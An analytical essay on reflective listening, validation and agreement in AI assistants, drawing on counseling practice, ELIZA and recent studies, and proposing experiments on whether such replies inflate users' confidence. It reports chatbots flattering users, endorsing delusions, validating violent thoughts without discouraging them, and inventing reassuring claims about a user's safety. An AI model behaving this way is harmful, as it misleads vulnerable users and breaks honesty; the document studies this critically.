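# Reflective listening in AI assistants and its effect on what users believe

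## Reflective listening in counseling and how it came into AI assistants

In reflective listening, a listener restates in their own words what a speaker said, meant or felt, so that the speaker can confirm or correct it. Each restatement is called a reflection. Psychotherapists took up the practice in the 1940s, and counselors, managers and interviewers later borrowed it. AI assistants, meaning general-purpose chatbots, now do something very similar. They often combine it with validation, which means saying that a person's feeling or reaction is understandable in their situation. A good reflection is evidence only that the listener has taken in the message, but a user may also treat it as evidence that the message is true or that the advice that follows is sound.

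Suppose a user types: "Dana told our manager in front of the whole team that I missed the deadline. Her figures reached me two days late. I'm about to email everyone and set the record straight. Good idea?" One assistant answers: "I wouldn't email everyone. I'd talk to Dana alone first, with the dated messages in hand, and go to your manager if that fails." Another gives the same advice word for word but first says: "You took the blame in front of your whole team for a delay that you trace to Dana's figures, and that sounds humiliating. Most people would find that upsetting." The first added sentence is a reflection, which restates the event and guesses at a feeling the user never mentioned. The second is validation. Although neither assistant has heard Dana's side and the advice is no better in the longer reply, the user who got that reply may come away surer of the advice, or surer of being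 in the right about Dana.

### From Rogers to motivational interviewing

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centered therapy, came to reflection by limiting what therapists should say. According to Arnold's *Behind the Mirror* (2014), a close reading of Rogers's work, Rogers told therapists in 1942 to withhold their interpretations and clarify only what the client had already said and understood. He did so partly because he feared that a counselor who chose the topics and supplied the insights could make the client dependent, and he worried about what the counselor's "persuasive powers" might do.

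The method then spread in a distorted form. In *Empathic* (1975), Rogers complained that people had reduced it to repeating the client's last words, and said that the word "reflect" had come to make him cringe. He meant a reflection to be a guess that the client could test. In his example, a man in a group session speaks in vaguely negative terms about his father. The group's leader suggests that he might be angry, and the man doesn't think so. The leader then suggests "dissatisfied", and the man says perhaps, with some doubt. When the leader suggests "disappointed", the man agrees at once and starts to talk about how long he has felt that way. Two of the three guesses missed, and the exchange worked because the man could say so. By 1986, Arnold reports, Rogers wanted every reflection to imply a question about whether it was accurate and an invitation to help correct it if it wasn't. He proposed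 a new name, "testing understandings". Since 1949 he had thought it wrong to tell clients flatly what they feel, because doing so makes the therapist the authority on the client's feelings.

Reflective listening spread beyond counseling early. Rogers and Farson (1957), in *Active Listening*, recommended it for everyday problems at work. In their example, a machinist tells his foreman that he has finally finished "that damned lathe setup". The foreman can simply hand out the next job, or he can first say something like "Had a pretty rough time of it?", which responds to the annoyance as well as the news. For heated discussions, Rogers and Farson proposed that each person restate the other's position to the other's satisfaction before making a point, without just parroting it. They also warned, in a point that applies to AI assistants, that telling people they are right is almost as destructive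 as telling them they are wrong, because praise makes it harder for people to bring up the faults that trouble them.

The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, a counseling style for people who are ambivalent about changing a habit such as drinking. It keeps Rogers's manner but not his reluctance to direct clients. The US government's Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) explains the method for counselors in *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019). One client statement can illustrate the kinds of reflection: "I know the drinking wrecks my sleep, but a few beers are all that gets me through the evening."

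| Kind | What a counselor might say | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflection | "A few beers get you through the evening." | Stays close to the client's words |
| Complex reflection | "Evenings have become lonely for you." | Adds a meaning the client did not state, and may be wrong |
| Double-sided reflection | "The beers get you through the evening, and they wreck your sleep." | Puts both sides together, with the reason for change last |
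| Summary | "You've been late for work twice, you miss feeling rested, and the drinking wrecks your sleep. Did I miss anything?" | Gathers this remark and earlier ones that the counselor has picked |

A complex reflection takes the most work. The counselor thinks of several things the client might mean, picks the most likely one given the conversation so far, offers it, and waits. If the client goes on to expand on it, the guess was probably right. If not, the counselor uses the client's response to make another guess.

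Counselors can steer clients by choosing which of their statements to reflect. SAMHSA calls statements in favor of change "change talk" and statements in favor of carrying on "sustain talk", and tells counselors to reinforce change talk by reflecting it. A double-sided reflection includes both, joined by "and", with the change talk second. The summary above leaves out the client's point about getting through the evening. Clients hear their own reasons for change three times: when they voice them, when the counselor reflects them, and again in the summary. Great Lakes ATTC, a training center for addiction counselors, says in a handout that clients will produce more of whichever kind of talk the counselor reflects. The handout isn't experimental evidence, but if the rule is even roughly right, a listener can push someone in a direction using only accurate reflections. The message about Dana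 contains only one side of a quarrel, so an accurate reflection of it will also contain only that side.

### What surrounds a reflection in therapy

Counselors reflect what clients say so that clients will explore their own thinking. Clients hear their thoughts said back to them, correct them, and take them further. SAMHSA adds that reflective listening establishes trust and lets a counselor be supportive without agreeing with specific statements. This trust is mostly the client's sense that it is safe to talk. A counselor who follows the method avoids arguing, prescribing, and falling into what SAMHSA calls the "expert trap", the role of the professional who has all the answers. Such a counselor makes few factual claims, so it matters little whether the client believes them.

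An assistant reflects in one sentence and gives an answer in the next. This is probably the most important difference from counseling, and it would remain even if the assistant reflected as skillfully as Rogers did. It leaves the user no pause in which to correct the reflection. A client can reject "angry" before the therapist relies on it, whereas the user in the example reads "humiliating" and the advice in the same message. The user can still object, but has to go back to do so.

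Counselors also work under conditions that an ordinary chat lacks:

- **Training and supervision.** Rogers and his students replayed recordings of their interviews until they could point to the response that had sent a session wrong. He thought people learned empathy fastest from supervisors who had it themselves. He also reported that therapists judge their own empathy poorly, while clients' judgments agree fairly well with those of outside raters.
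- **A duty to the client.** SAMHSA's guidance puts the client's needs ahead of those of the counselor and the organization.
- **An agreed goal.** Counselor and client settle together what the conversation is for, and in motivational interviewing something becomes a goal for change only when the client says so.

The steering is defensible because of the last condition. A client who has come to talk about drinking has some idea of which direction the counselor favors. A user asking about an email to the team has not agreed to be steered, and the assistant may not favor any direction, in which case its reflections will tend to strengthen whatever view the user already held.

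### From ELIZA to language models

The first machine to reflect users' statements back to them was ELIZA, a program developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's sentences (Weizenbaum, 1966). ELIZA scanned the input for keywords, some of which outranked others. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence and rules for reassembling the parts. For example, a template that looked for "you" followed later by "me" split "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule dropped the first part, swapped the pronouns and added a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program handled "hate" as a string of letters and would have done the same with any other word in that position. If it found no keyword, it printed either a remark with no content or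 a response it had made from an earlier sentence.

Weizenbaum modeled the program on a Rogerian therapist because a therapist is one of the few people who can act as if they knew almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum noted that the speaker makes this assumption and that it helps them keep feeling heard and understood, whether or not it is true. People did confide in the program and wanted privacy to do it, according to the title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum also wrote that if such a simple program could maintain an illusion of understanding, it could perhaps also create an illusion of judgment worth believing, and he saw a danger in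 that.

Today's assistants run on language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. They have no list of templates, yet their replies to people in distress follow a common template fairly closely. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) looked for a pattern in which a reply opens with at most one expression of emotion and then alternates paraphrase and validation. On its measure of how commonly replies fit this pattern, human writers scored 61.0 in the first study and three models scored between 88.1 and 92.1. In the second study, human writers scored 11.7 and the models scored between 61.9 and 87.9. The human score differed so much between the studies that the size of the gap means little, but the models scored higher in both.

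Other studies of emotional support have similar findings. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and models as supporters, found that models relied on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement, while people used fifteen strategies more evenly. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of replies to people who had suffered verbal harassment, model replies scored 76.67 for positive emotional tone, compared with 26.69 for replies from mental health professionals. The study attributes the difference to more validation in the model replies, though a tone score measures validation only indirectly. The model replies also scored higher on "clout", a measure of how assured the language sounds (76.10 against 63.43). The effect of reflecting is therefore hard to isolate, because warmth and confident language tend to occur together in real replies.

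Why do models write like this? Three causes are plausible:

- **Human text.** The writing from which models learn includes a great deal of sympathetic conversation, and presumably some counseling material.
- **Training on human preferences.** Developers have people compare replies and then train the model toward the ones they prefer.
- **Instructions.** A developer can simply tell the model to be warm, or to reflect.

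Only the last of these is directly documented, and the documentation covers specialized systems, not the instructions companies give their general-purpose assistants. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to act as a therapist and describes simple, complex and two-sided reflections for it to use. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) defines "reflective statements" and "emotional validation" as separate strategies for its system, and specifies that validation should not endorse inaccurate beliefs. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) recommends that automated interviewers paraphrase the participant's specific words.

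For general assistants, the other two causes are inferences, though fairly well supported. The human score of 61.0 shows that the template exists in human writing, so models could have learned it there. But the models exceeded the human rate in both studies, which imitation alone does not easily explain. Preference training might explain it, since it rewards replies that people like, and people like these. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* found similar templates across three model families and suggests that differences in training therefore mattered little. That does not separate the two causes, because developers of all three families used both human text and preference training. Comparing one model before and after its preference training would be a much better test.

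### Trust, reliance and the four-step argument

Trust here means the user's expectation that the assistant is right and well disposed, and trustworthiness is how far the assistant deserves that expectation. Reliance means acting on what the assistant says. Users often show trust without reliance, or reliance without trust. For example, a user can rate the reply about Dana highly and then email the whole team anyway, while another may doubt the assistant but follow its advice because nobody else is available. Reflections most directly affect whether the user expects the assistant to be well disposed. They can make the user's beliefs less accurate only if they also affect whether the user expects the assistant to be right, or change the user's opinion of their own case.

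The suspicion that it does so can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. Assistants reflect and validate often.
2. This makes users feel heard, that is, gives them the sense that the listener has understood and accepted what they said.
3. Feeling heard raises users' confidence in the assistant's answers or in their own views.
4. Nothing about accuracy justifies the rise.

The first step holds up well for emotional support, where a kind reply more or less consists of reflecting, but it is much less clear how often assistants reflect when someone asks about a tax form. Weizenbaum thought he saw the second step in 1966 but did not measure it. The third step includes two separate claims, which can lead a user to opposite actions. In the quarrel over the deadline, more confidence in the assistant means dropping the email to the team, while more confidence in one's own view of Dana might mean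 sending it. An experiment that finds one of these effects therefore does not establish the other.

The fourth step needs a small exception. An assistant can be wrong because it misread the question, and a correct paraphrase makes that less likely, so it justifies a little more confidence in the answer, though not in the assistant's view of whose fault the delay was. Rogers reported that, in the studies he reviewed, how empathic a climate therapists created had no relation to their intellectual competence or diagnostic skill, and the relation with diagnostic skill may even have been negative. Those were old studies of human therapists and may not apply to machines, but they are a reason not to treat a listener's warmth as a sign that the listener is right.

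## How paraphrase, mirroring, validation and agreement differ

Before giving advice, the assistant could offer the user who asked about emailing the team any of four warm sentences. With each one, the assistant would make a different claim, which different facts would prove wrong. The sentences still sound much alike, and someone who has just had a bad meeting would probably welcome all of them.

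| Move | A reply to the message about Dana | What the assistant vouches for | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | "In front of the whole team!" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | "You're saying that Dana blamed you for a delay and that her own figures came late." | The user said or meant this | The user answers, "No, that's not what I meant" |
| Validation | "It makes sense that you're upset after she blamed you in public." | The reaction is understandable in this situation | The reaction doesn't fit the situation, or the situation was different |
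| Agreement | "Dana was wrong to blame you." | The user's claim is true, or their conduct right | The facts about Dana and the figures |

The user is the best judge of whether a paraphrase is right, and the assistant can produce one without knowing anything about the office. The assistant doesn't know enough to agree, because it has heard only one side of the quarrel. Validation is harder to classify because it makes a judgment about people (someone in this situation would plausibly react this way) and usually also assumes that the situation is as the user described it, an assumption that causes most of the trouble with validation.

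Mirroring copies words, tone or style. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026), a study of people who often turn to AI for emotional support, describes a user who opened a message with "lol" in parentheses and got a reply that opened with "LOL" in parentheses. ELIZA's pronoun-swapping was also mirroring. A program can mirror a message without understanding it, so mirroring can't get the user's meaning wrong and isn't evidence that the program understood it, although it may well feel like understanding.

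One way to tell these responses apart is to remove everything the user said from the reply and look at what remains. A faithful paraphrase leaves only an implied "Have I got that right?" Validation leaves the judgment that the user's reaction fits the situation, and agreement leaves a judgment about Dana.

### Linehan's levels of validation

The most careful account of validation comes from dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed and which therapists use with borderline personality disorder, among other conditions. It was arguably the first psychotherapy to turn validation into something a clinician could follow as a procedure, according to Psychiatric Times' *Validation of Minoritized Experiences*. Linehan distinguished six levels, which Triangle Area DBT's *Validation by the Six Levels* and Sheppard Pratt's *Self-Validation* explain for lay readers:

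1. Pay attention to the person.
2. Reflect back what they expressed, without judging or interpreting it.
3. Put into words a feeling or thought they have not voiced, and check it with them.
4. Explain the reaction by its causes, such as past learning, hunger or wrong information.
5. Treat the reaction as normal, one that most people would have in the same situation.
6. Be "radically genuine", which Psychotherapy Academy's *Six Levels of Validation in DBT* describes as engaging authentically, as a human being and an equal.

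Linehan therefore uses "validation" much more broadly than it is used here. Level two is a simple reflection and level three a complex one. Triangle Area DBT stresses that a listener can acknowledge someone at level two without agreeing with them. The listener says that a reaction makes sense only at levels four and five. At level four, it makes sense given how the person came to have it, which can be true even if they have their facts wrong. At level five, it makes sense given the actual situation, so the listener needs to know what that situation is.

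DBT therapists also have a rule against "validating the invalid". In Clearview Treatment's *The Role of Validation in BPD Treatment*, Shari Manning gives the example of someone who is five feet seven, weighs 80 pounds and says "I'm fat". A relative who answered "Yes, you are fat" would be validating the invalid. By the definitions above, that answer is agreement with a false claim. The relative could still say how miserable it must be to feel that way about one's body. The rule also covers conduct. A therapist can explain why a patient threw a plate without calling it a normal thing to do.

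Psychiatric Times reports that clinicians learn to validate at the highest level possible. This is reasonable for a therapist who has known the patient for months and can judge whether level five is possible. An assistant that has read one message can write a level-five sentence as easily as a level-four one, but it usually can't tell whether the level-five sentence is true.

Some critics thought even level four went too far. Linehan's approach allowed a therapist to tell a patient that, after all they had been through, their suicidal thoughts made sense. According to The Carlat Report's *Wounded Healers*, critics said this encouraged dangerous behavior and could reinforce the illness. The therapist in this example explains the thoughts without endorsing suicide, but the critics worried about how patients would interpret the sentence, which no definition can settle.

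### Hard cases

An assistant can accurately paraphrase a false belief without agreeing with it. If a user writes that astronauts never reached the moon, the assistant can truthfully reply, "You think the landings were staged, because the flag seems to move." The phrase "you think" attributes the belief to the user, as "you're saying" would. "You've noticed" or "you've realized" would turn the paraphrase into agreement, because people can only notice or realize things that are true.

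When an assistant paraphrases a mistaken claim without correcting it, the user may mistake the paraphrase for agreement, because people who ask an assistant a question generally expect it to point out mistakes. Experiments can test whether users do this.

Now suppose that Dana sent her figures on time and they went to the user's spam folder. If the assistant writes "Anyone would feel betrayed", the word "betrayed" describes what Dana did as well as how the user feels, and she didn't betray anyone. "Anyone" also makes it a level-five statement about a situation that never arose. "I can see why you're angry, since as far as you know her figures came late" would still be true, because it explains the anger by what the user believed. Level four allows for mistaken beliefs like this one. Triangle Area DBT gives the example of someone who had the wrong time for an appointment. The assistant has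 no way to know about the spam folder, which is a good reason to prefer the sentence that would still be true if the user found the figures there.

A complex reflection adds meaning that the user may or may not be able to confirm. "That sounds humiliating" is a guess about the user's feelings, which the user knows best. "So Dana has been trying to make you look bad" is a guess about Dana's motives. The user can reply "Yes, exactly!", but that doesn't confirm the guess, because the user doesn't know Dana's motives either. The user and the assistant have made a new accusation without new evidence, and the user may later remember it as their own idea. Rogers's remedy of asking the client to correct the guess works only when the client knows enough to correct it. A complex reflection about the outside world is better treated as a claim by the assistant.

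A summary can also restate an idea in grander terms. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) quotes a chatbot that described a user's idea as "the architectural shift you've just articulated" and predicted that it would become "multibillion-dollar IP". The prediction is easy to recognize as praise. "Architectural shift" is less obvious because it is phrased as a label for what the user proposed. Users also have less reason to object to it. Someone wrongly described as humiliated will probably say so, but few people will write back that their idea was more ordinary than the assistant made it sound. If the user then builds on the grander version, the next summary starts from there.

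### How coders tell the moves apart

To count these moves, researchers need rules that different readers will apply in the same way, and motivational interviewing has manuals that provide them. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, have coders count simple and complex reflections separately and code persuasion as its own behavior, even when the client has given permission for it. *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, merges two earlier systems and also counts what the client does. Coders can make these counts without knowing whether the client's story is true. The counts are therefore suited to checking whether a counselor has listened, but they would not pick out a reflection that implicitly endorses a false claim.

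Schwab-Reese, Short and colleagues (2024) came closer to the distinctions needed here in *Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services*. They coded 314 text and chat conversations from a US child-abuse hotline with 127 codes. They separated paraphrasing from interpretation, in which counselors added their own view of the situation, and had separate codes for validation. They grouped praise and apologies as "evaluation-based language" because such statements contain the counselor's own assessment. The coders reached 95% agreement in a pilot round.

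The most detailed scheme for AI assistants is the inventory of 28 codes that Moore and colleagues built to describe delusional conversations. Its code for reflective summaries covers messages that restate the user's words to show understanding. It excludes summaries the user asked for, repetitions of a single word or short phrase, and interpretations that add new content. For example, the codebook excludes "It sounds like an incredibly painful and unfair experience" because it extrapolates. The code therefore covers roughly paraphrase and leaves out most mirroring and complex reflection.

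The inventory separates validation from agreement much less strictly. Its "positive affirmation" code covers praise and endorsement of the user's ideas as well as emotional validation without any praise, so "Your idea is right" and "it's understandable that you're upset" add to the same count. For self-harm and violence, the codebook does separate validating a feeling from encouraging the act. But one of its model examples of validating anger tells the user that they "made the right decision in setting firm boundaries" and that the other man's behavior suggests immaturity, which is agreement based on only one side of the story. If specialists mix the two in a codebook, it isn't surprising that assistants do so in conversation.

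### Are reflective summaries sycophantic?

Moore and colleagues classify the reflective summary as sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. They define the category as behaviors that align with, affirm or elevate users and their ideas.

The conversations they studied give some support for this. The team often saw chatbots rephrase and extend what a user had said, then flatter the user by saying that they were unique and that their thoughts had grand implications. The codebook's model example of a reflective summary also supports the classification well. A user has described a magnetic energy system, and the chatbot replies that the user has "essentially outlined a system that" stores magnetic energy in a stable plasma arc. The chatbot never addresses whether such a system would work, and an inventor could easily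 read the reply as a technical opinion.

The case against seems stronger. A faithful summary doesn't sacrifice accuracy, and an assistant that plans to disagree has good reason to start with one, since the user could otherwise reply that it missed the point. The code also excludes added content, so the features that make the flattering messages harmful fall under other codes.

In a later experiment, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave a range of older and newer models transcripts of real conversations from 18 of these users, up to a given user message, and had each model write the next reply. Another model scored the replies with the same codes. The percentages below are the shares of replies that showed each behavior.

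| Model | Reflective summary | Positive affirmation | Grand significance | Endorsing delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.7 | 88.6 | 45.1 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.0 | 61.7 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.1 | 73.8 | 22.3 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 16.7 | 79.4 | 49.6 | 61.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 33.6 | 76.6 | 49.1 | 62.3 |

GPT-5.4 summarized more often than GPT-4o and endorsed delusions about a thirtieth as often. Grok 4.20 summarized slightly more than GPT-5.4 and endorsed delusions in most of its replies. A reader could therefore infer very little about whether a model goes along with a delusion from how often it summarizes. The comparison is rough because the team scored each behavior on its own set of conversations, chosen because the original chatbot had shown that behavior in them.

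*DelusionEval* counts reflective summaries as sycophancy, so a developer could lower a model's score by training it to stop summarizing, without changing what it endorses. GPT-5.4's unweighted average across the five sycophancy codes is about 21%, and reflective summaries contribute 6 percentage points of that. Another 12 points come from positive affirmation, and the published rates don't show how much of that was agreement and how much was ordinary kindness.

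### What the chat logs show

Moore and colleagues studied chat logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people with such experiences. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. They developed the codes by reading, then had the language model Gemini 3 Flash score each message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes. A message counted as a reflective summary only if it scored at least 9.

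On this count, reflective summaries appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages. The paper's text calls this the most common sycophantic behavior, but the paper reports higher rates for two others. The next sentence gives 37.5% for messages that ascribe grand significance to the user or their ideas, and the appendix gives 65.0% for positive affirmation. All three figures are averages of the participants' individual rates, which keeps a few very heavy users from dominating. By raw count, reflective summaries (78,264) come slightly ahead of grand significance (75,450) but far behind positive affirmation (134,628). The paper also gives two figures for sycophancy as a whole, "more than 80%" of chatbot messages in the introduction and "more than 70%" in a figure caption. The appendix has no total for the category that would show which is correct.

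A bigger problem is that the model may have counted the wrong messages. The researchers checked it against human raters on 560 messages and found a kappa of .566. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, so this is moderate agreement, close to the .613 that the human raters reached among themselves. But the .566 figure pools all 28 codes, and the kappa for reflective summaries alone was .355. Among the 20 messages checked for this code, the model marked nine as reflective summaries, and a majority of the human raters agreed on only three of those. If the same held throughout the logs, the true rate would be nearer 12% than 36%. Nine messages are far too few to establish the lower rate, but they are enough to make the 36.3% figure unreliable as evidence.

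Moore and colleagues suggest that the model may be better than people at spotting summaries, but their example offers little support for this. A user asks whether a passage shows someone talking about a table read, and the chatbot answers, "Yes. That's exactly the moment", then elaborates. All three human raters judged that this was not a reflective summary. They were probably right, since the chatbot is answering a question and confirming the user's guess.

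In the logs, after the 69 messages in which users voiced suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. After 82 messages with thoughts of violence, they validated the feelings in 59.6% of cases and discouraged violence in only 16.7%. A therapist following Linehan would validate the feeling and also work against the act, but these chatbots often only validated the feeling.

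These findings don't show how common the moves are among ordinary users, because everyone in the sample had reported harm. They also can't show what the moves cause, because there is no comparison group of similar users whose chatbots summarized less. In addition, a user who already has an elaborate theory gives a chatbot more to summarize.

### How often assistants use the moves

*Generative Confidants* comes closest to providing evidence from everyday use. Volpato and colleagues recruited 24 adults who used generative AI for emotional support at least weekly and were not taking mental-health medication. The participants kept a diary of these conversations for two weeks and then gave interviews. Twenty-two also uploaded transcripts, for a total of 75. The chatbots' messages averaged 266 words, compared with 38 for the users'.

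The researchers counted how many participants had each kind of reply at least once in their transcripts. Chatbots reflected emotions for 14 participants, with openings such as "It sounds like you're going through...", and normalized or validated feelings for 15. They adopted the user's style or a form of address the user liked for 10. They were highly agreeable, with replies such as "You're absolutely right", for only 6. Validation was much more widespread than conspicuous agreement in this sample. That is mildly reassuring, although a chatbot that validates a one-sided story can take its facts for granted without writing "you're right".

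Some of the chatbot's reassurances were factual claims. One participant had cut off contact with an abusive relative and was afraid of being found. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in that situation and that none of them "have been found or harassed by their abusers". This reply goes well beyond validating the fear, because it makes a claim about the participant's safety and supports it with experience that a chatbot does not have.

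Participants said that a chatbot's accurate grasp of their situation was crucial to their trust in it, which fits the suspicion that reflections raise trust. Yet half of them worried about chatbots that tell people what they want to hear, and most said they judged the answers for themselves. The participants had chosen to keep using AI in this way, and they chose which conversations to upload. The counts show how many participants received each kind of reply at least once, not how often they received it.

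Human supporters also reflect a great deal. On the child-abuse hotline, Schwab-Reese and colleagues found paraphrasing in 170 of the 314 conversations and interpretation in 125. More reflection was not clearly better, since the conversations that help-seekers rated as most successful tended to contain fewer statements about emotions, and their counselors tailored comments more closely to the situation.

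No published study appears to have counted these moves in a random sample of everyday conversations with an assistant. So the first step of the argument, that assistants reflect and validate often, is close to untested outside emotional support. How much this matters depends on whether we count conversations or people. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate from Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", a category that includes emotional support, advice and companionship. They also cite a survey in which 24% of US adults said they had used chatbots for mental health. If assistants reflected and validated only in such conversations, the first step would hold for a small share of chats but a large share of people. It may hold more widely, because a classifier could easily file a message like the one about Dana, which is a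 question about an email, under work.

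## When a gain in confidence is unwarranted and how to measure it

After a warm reply, the user who asked about emailing the team could be more confident of three different things. The first is that the assistant is reliable, a belief the user will carry over to the next question on any topic. The second is that this answer is right and a private talk with Dana is better than an email to everyone. The third is that the user's own view is right, meaning that Dana caused the delay and should not have blamed anyone else for it.

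These beliefs can change independently. In this case, the first two are reasons not to send the email, while the third may be a reason to send it. If the assistant had endorsed the email, belief in the answer and in the plan would have risen together, and a researcher who asked about only one could not tell which belief the change started with.

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that discussions of trust in an AI system should state what the user trusts it to do, which they call a contract. Trusting an assistant to take in what the user says is a different contract from trusting it to be right about the user's office, and a reflection is good evidence about the first but weak evidence about the second.

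### Unsupported and excessive confidence

A gain in confidence can be unwarranted in two ways. It is unsupported if the user has learned nothing that makes the belief more likely to be true, and excessive if the user ends up more confident than the accuracy of the belief justifies.

Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system better or worse would change the trust. A user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface has unwarranted trust. Well-funded teams tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the model may in fact be good, but the user would trust it just as much if someone made its predictions worse. A validating sentence such as "that sounds humiliating" resembles the interface, since an assistant can write it before good or bad advice.

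Whether confidence is excessive depends on where it ends up. Say that the assistant gets 80% of questions like this one right:

| What happens | Confidence before | Confidence after | Unsupported? | Excessive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A validating sentence reassures a wary user | 60% | 75% | Yes | No |
| The same sentence reassures a user whose confidence was about right | 80% | 95% | Yes | Yes |
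| A wary user looks up how often the assistant has been right | 60% | 80% | No | No |
| A user who already trusts too much sees it get one more question right | 90% | 91% | No | Yes |

Suppose a wary user trusts an assistant too little, and a validating sentence happens to bring that trust closer to the assistant's actual accuracy. The gain in trust is unwarranted because the sentence gave no evidence that the assistant is reliable, but it isn't excessive. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted. The gain does no harm for this one answer, but the sentence would have had the same effect if the assistant had been right only 40% of the time, so a developer can't count on such sentences to make trust more accurate.

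Researchers can detect unsupported confidence without knowing whether a user's belief is true. If two groups get the same advice, and the replies differ only in a sentence that has no bearing on whether the advice is good, any difference in the groups' average confidence is unsupported. To show that confidence is excessive, researchers need to know how often the belief is true. For much of the personal advice people ask assistants for, there are no established right answers to check against.

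### When an accurate paraphrase is evidence

The best objection to this is that an accurate paraphrase makes a misreading less likely, and so justifies a little more confidence in the answer. A worked example shows how much more confidence is justified.

Suppose a system misunderstands 10% of questions. It answers correctly 90% of the time when it has understood and 10% of the time when it hasn't. Before seeing any paraphrase, a user should put the chance of a right answer at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Now suppose the system first paraphrases the question, and the paraphrase exposes every misunderstanding. A user who reads an accurate paraphrase knows that the system understood, and should raise the estimate to 0.90.

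If the system misunderstands only 1% of questions, the user should start at 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892. The accurate paraphrase again justifies going up to 0.90, which is now a rise of less than one percentage point. In general, if the system misunderstands a share *m* of questions and is right with probability *a* when it understands and *b* when it doesn't, the justified rise is

$$m(a-b).$$

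The better a system understands plain messages, the less a user can learn about its answers from its paraphrases. Current assistants probably misread messages like the one about Dana far less than 10% of the time. If a system misunderstood 1% of questions, and a paraphrase raised users' confidence in the answer by five percentage points, more than four of those points would be unwarranted.

The example also assumes that the paraphrase exposes every misunderstanding. If it exposed only half of them in the 10% case, an accurate-looking paraphrase would justify raising confidence to about 0.86, not 0.90. A paraphrase also adds little when the advice alone shows that the assistant understood, as it often does. For example, an assistant that recommends taking "the dated messages" to Dana has evidently grasped that the dispute is about dates.

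An inaccurate paraphrase should lower the user's confidence. In the 10% of cases where the user sees that the system misunderstood the question, confidence should drop to 0.10. Averaging this with the 0.90 justified in the other 90% of cases gives 0.82, which is where the user started. So if a paraphrasing assistant raises users' average confidence across all its replies, the rise is unsupported unless the answers have also improved. They can improve if the user corrects a bad paraphrase and the system then answers the right question, which is the benefit Rogers wanted from testing understandings. If users corrected every misunderstanding, the system would be right 90% of the time.

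Researchers can test why paraphrases raise users' confidence, if they do, by including a few that misstate the user's message. Users who treat a paraphrase as evidence that the assistant understood them should lose most of their confidence in the answer that follows. If users stay just as confident, they are responding to something else, perhaps the attention or the tone.

None of this supports the user's view of Dana, because an accurate paraphrase of a one-sided story is not evidence that the story is true.

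### Building the comparison

The researcher first writes the replies, giving every group the same advice, word for word, on each question so that the groups differ only in the text around it. Having a model write separate "warm" and "neutral" replies is unsuitable because the warm one is likely to give different advice and sound more assured.

Next, the researcher randomizes paraphrase, validation and agreement independently, which gives eight combinations. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* points out that affirming a participant's contribution and endorsing the participant's claim have different consequences for an interview, and that the automated interviewer treated them as one act. An experiment that compares "empathetic" with "plain" replies also combines them, so if confidence rises, the researcher can't tell whether the cause was a harmless paraphrase or agreement with the user.

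Wherever one of the moves is absent, a filler sentence of equal length replaces it, such as "Teams handle missed deadlines in many different ways, and practices vary between companies." A ninth group gets the advice with no reflection or filler. Comparing paraphrase with filler shows the effect of the paraphrase's content, and comparing filler with the advice alone shows the effect of length.

Length needs care because it affects confidence by itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers with explanations of different lengths and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Across the three experiments, median lengths were 64 to 115 words for long explanations, 24 to 34 for short ones, and about 9 for the shortest replies, which gave only an answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".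 People were most confident after long explanations and least confident after the shortest replies, but longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are old by now, but the finding is about readers, and there is no obvious reason why they would have changed.

Before running the experiment, the researcher should have raters who don't know its purpose label each sentence, to confirm that the paraphrases contain no validation. The raters could start from the coding rules in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. Under those rules, statements that describe the person's situation are paraphrase, statements that acknowledge or affirm feelings, such as "That makes sense", are validation, and coders split a sentence that does both. This experiment needs a stricter rule for sentences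 like "It sounds like you did everything you could". The paper counts that sentence as a paraphrase, but in the quarrel with Dana it would come close to agreement unless the user had said it first.

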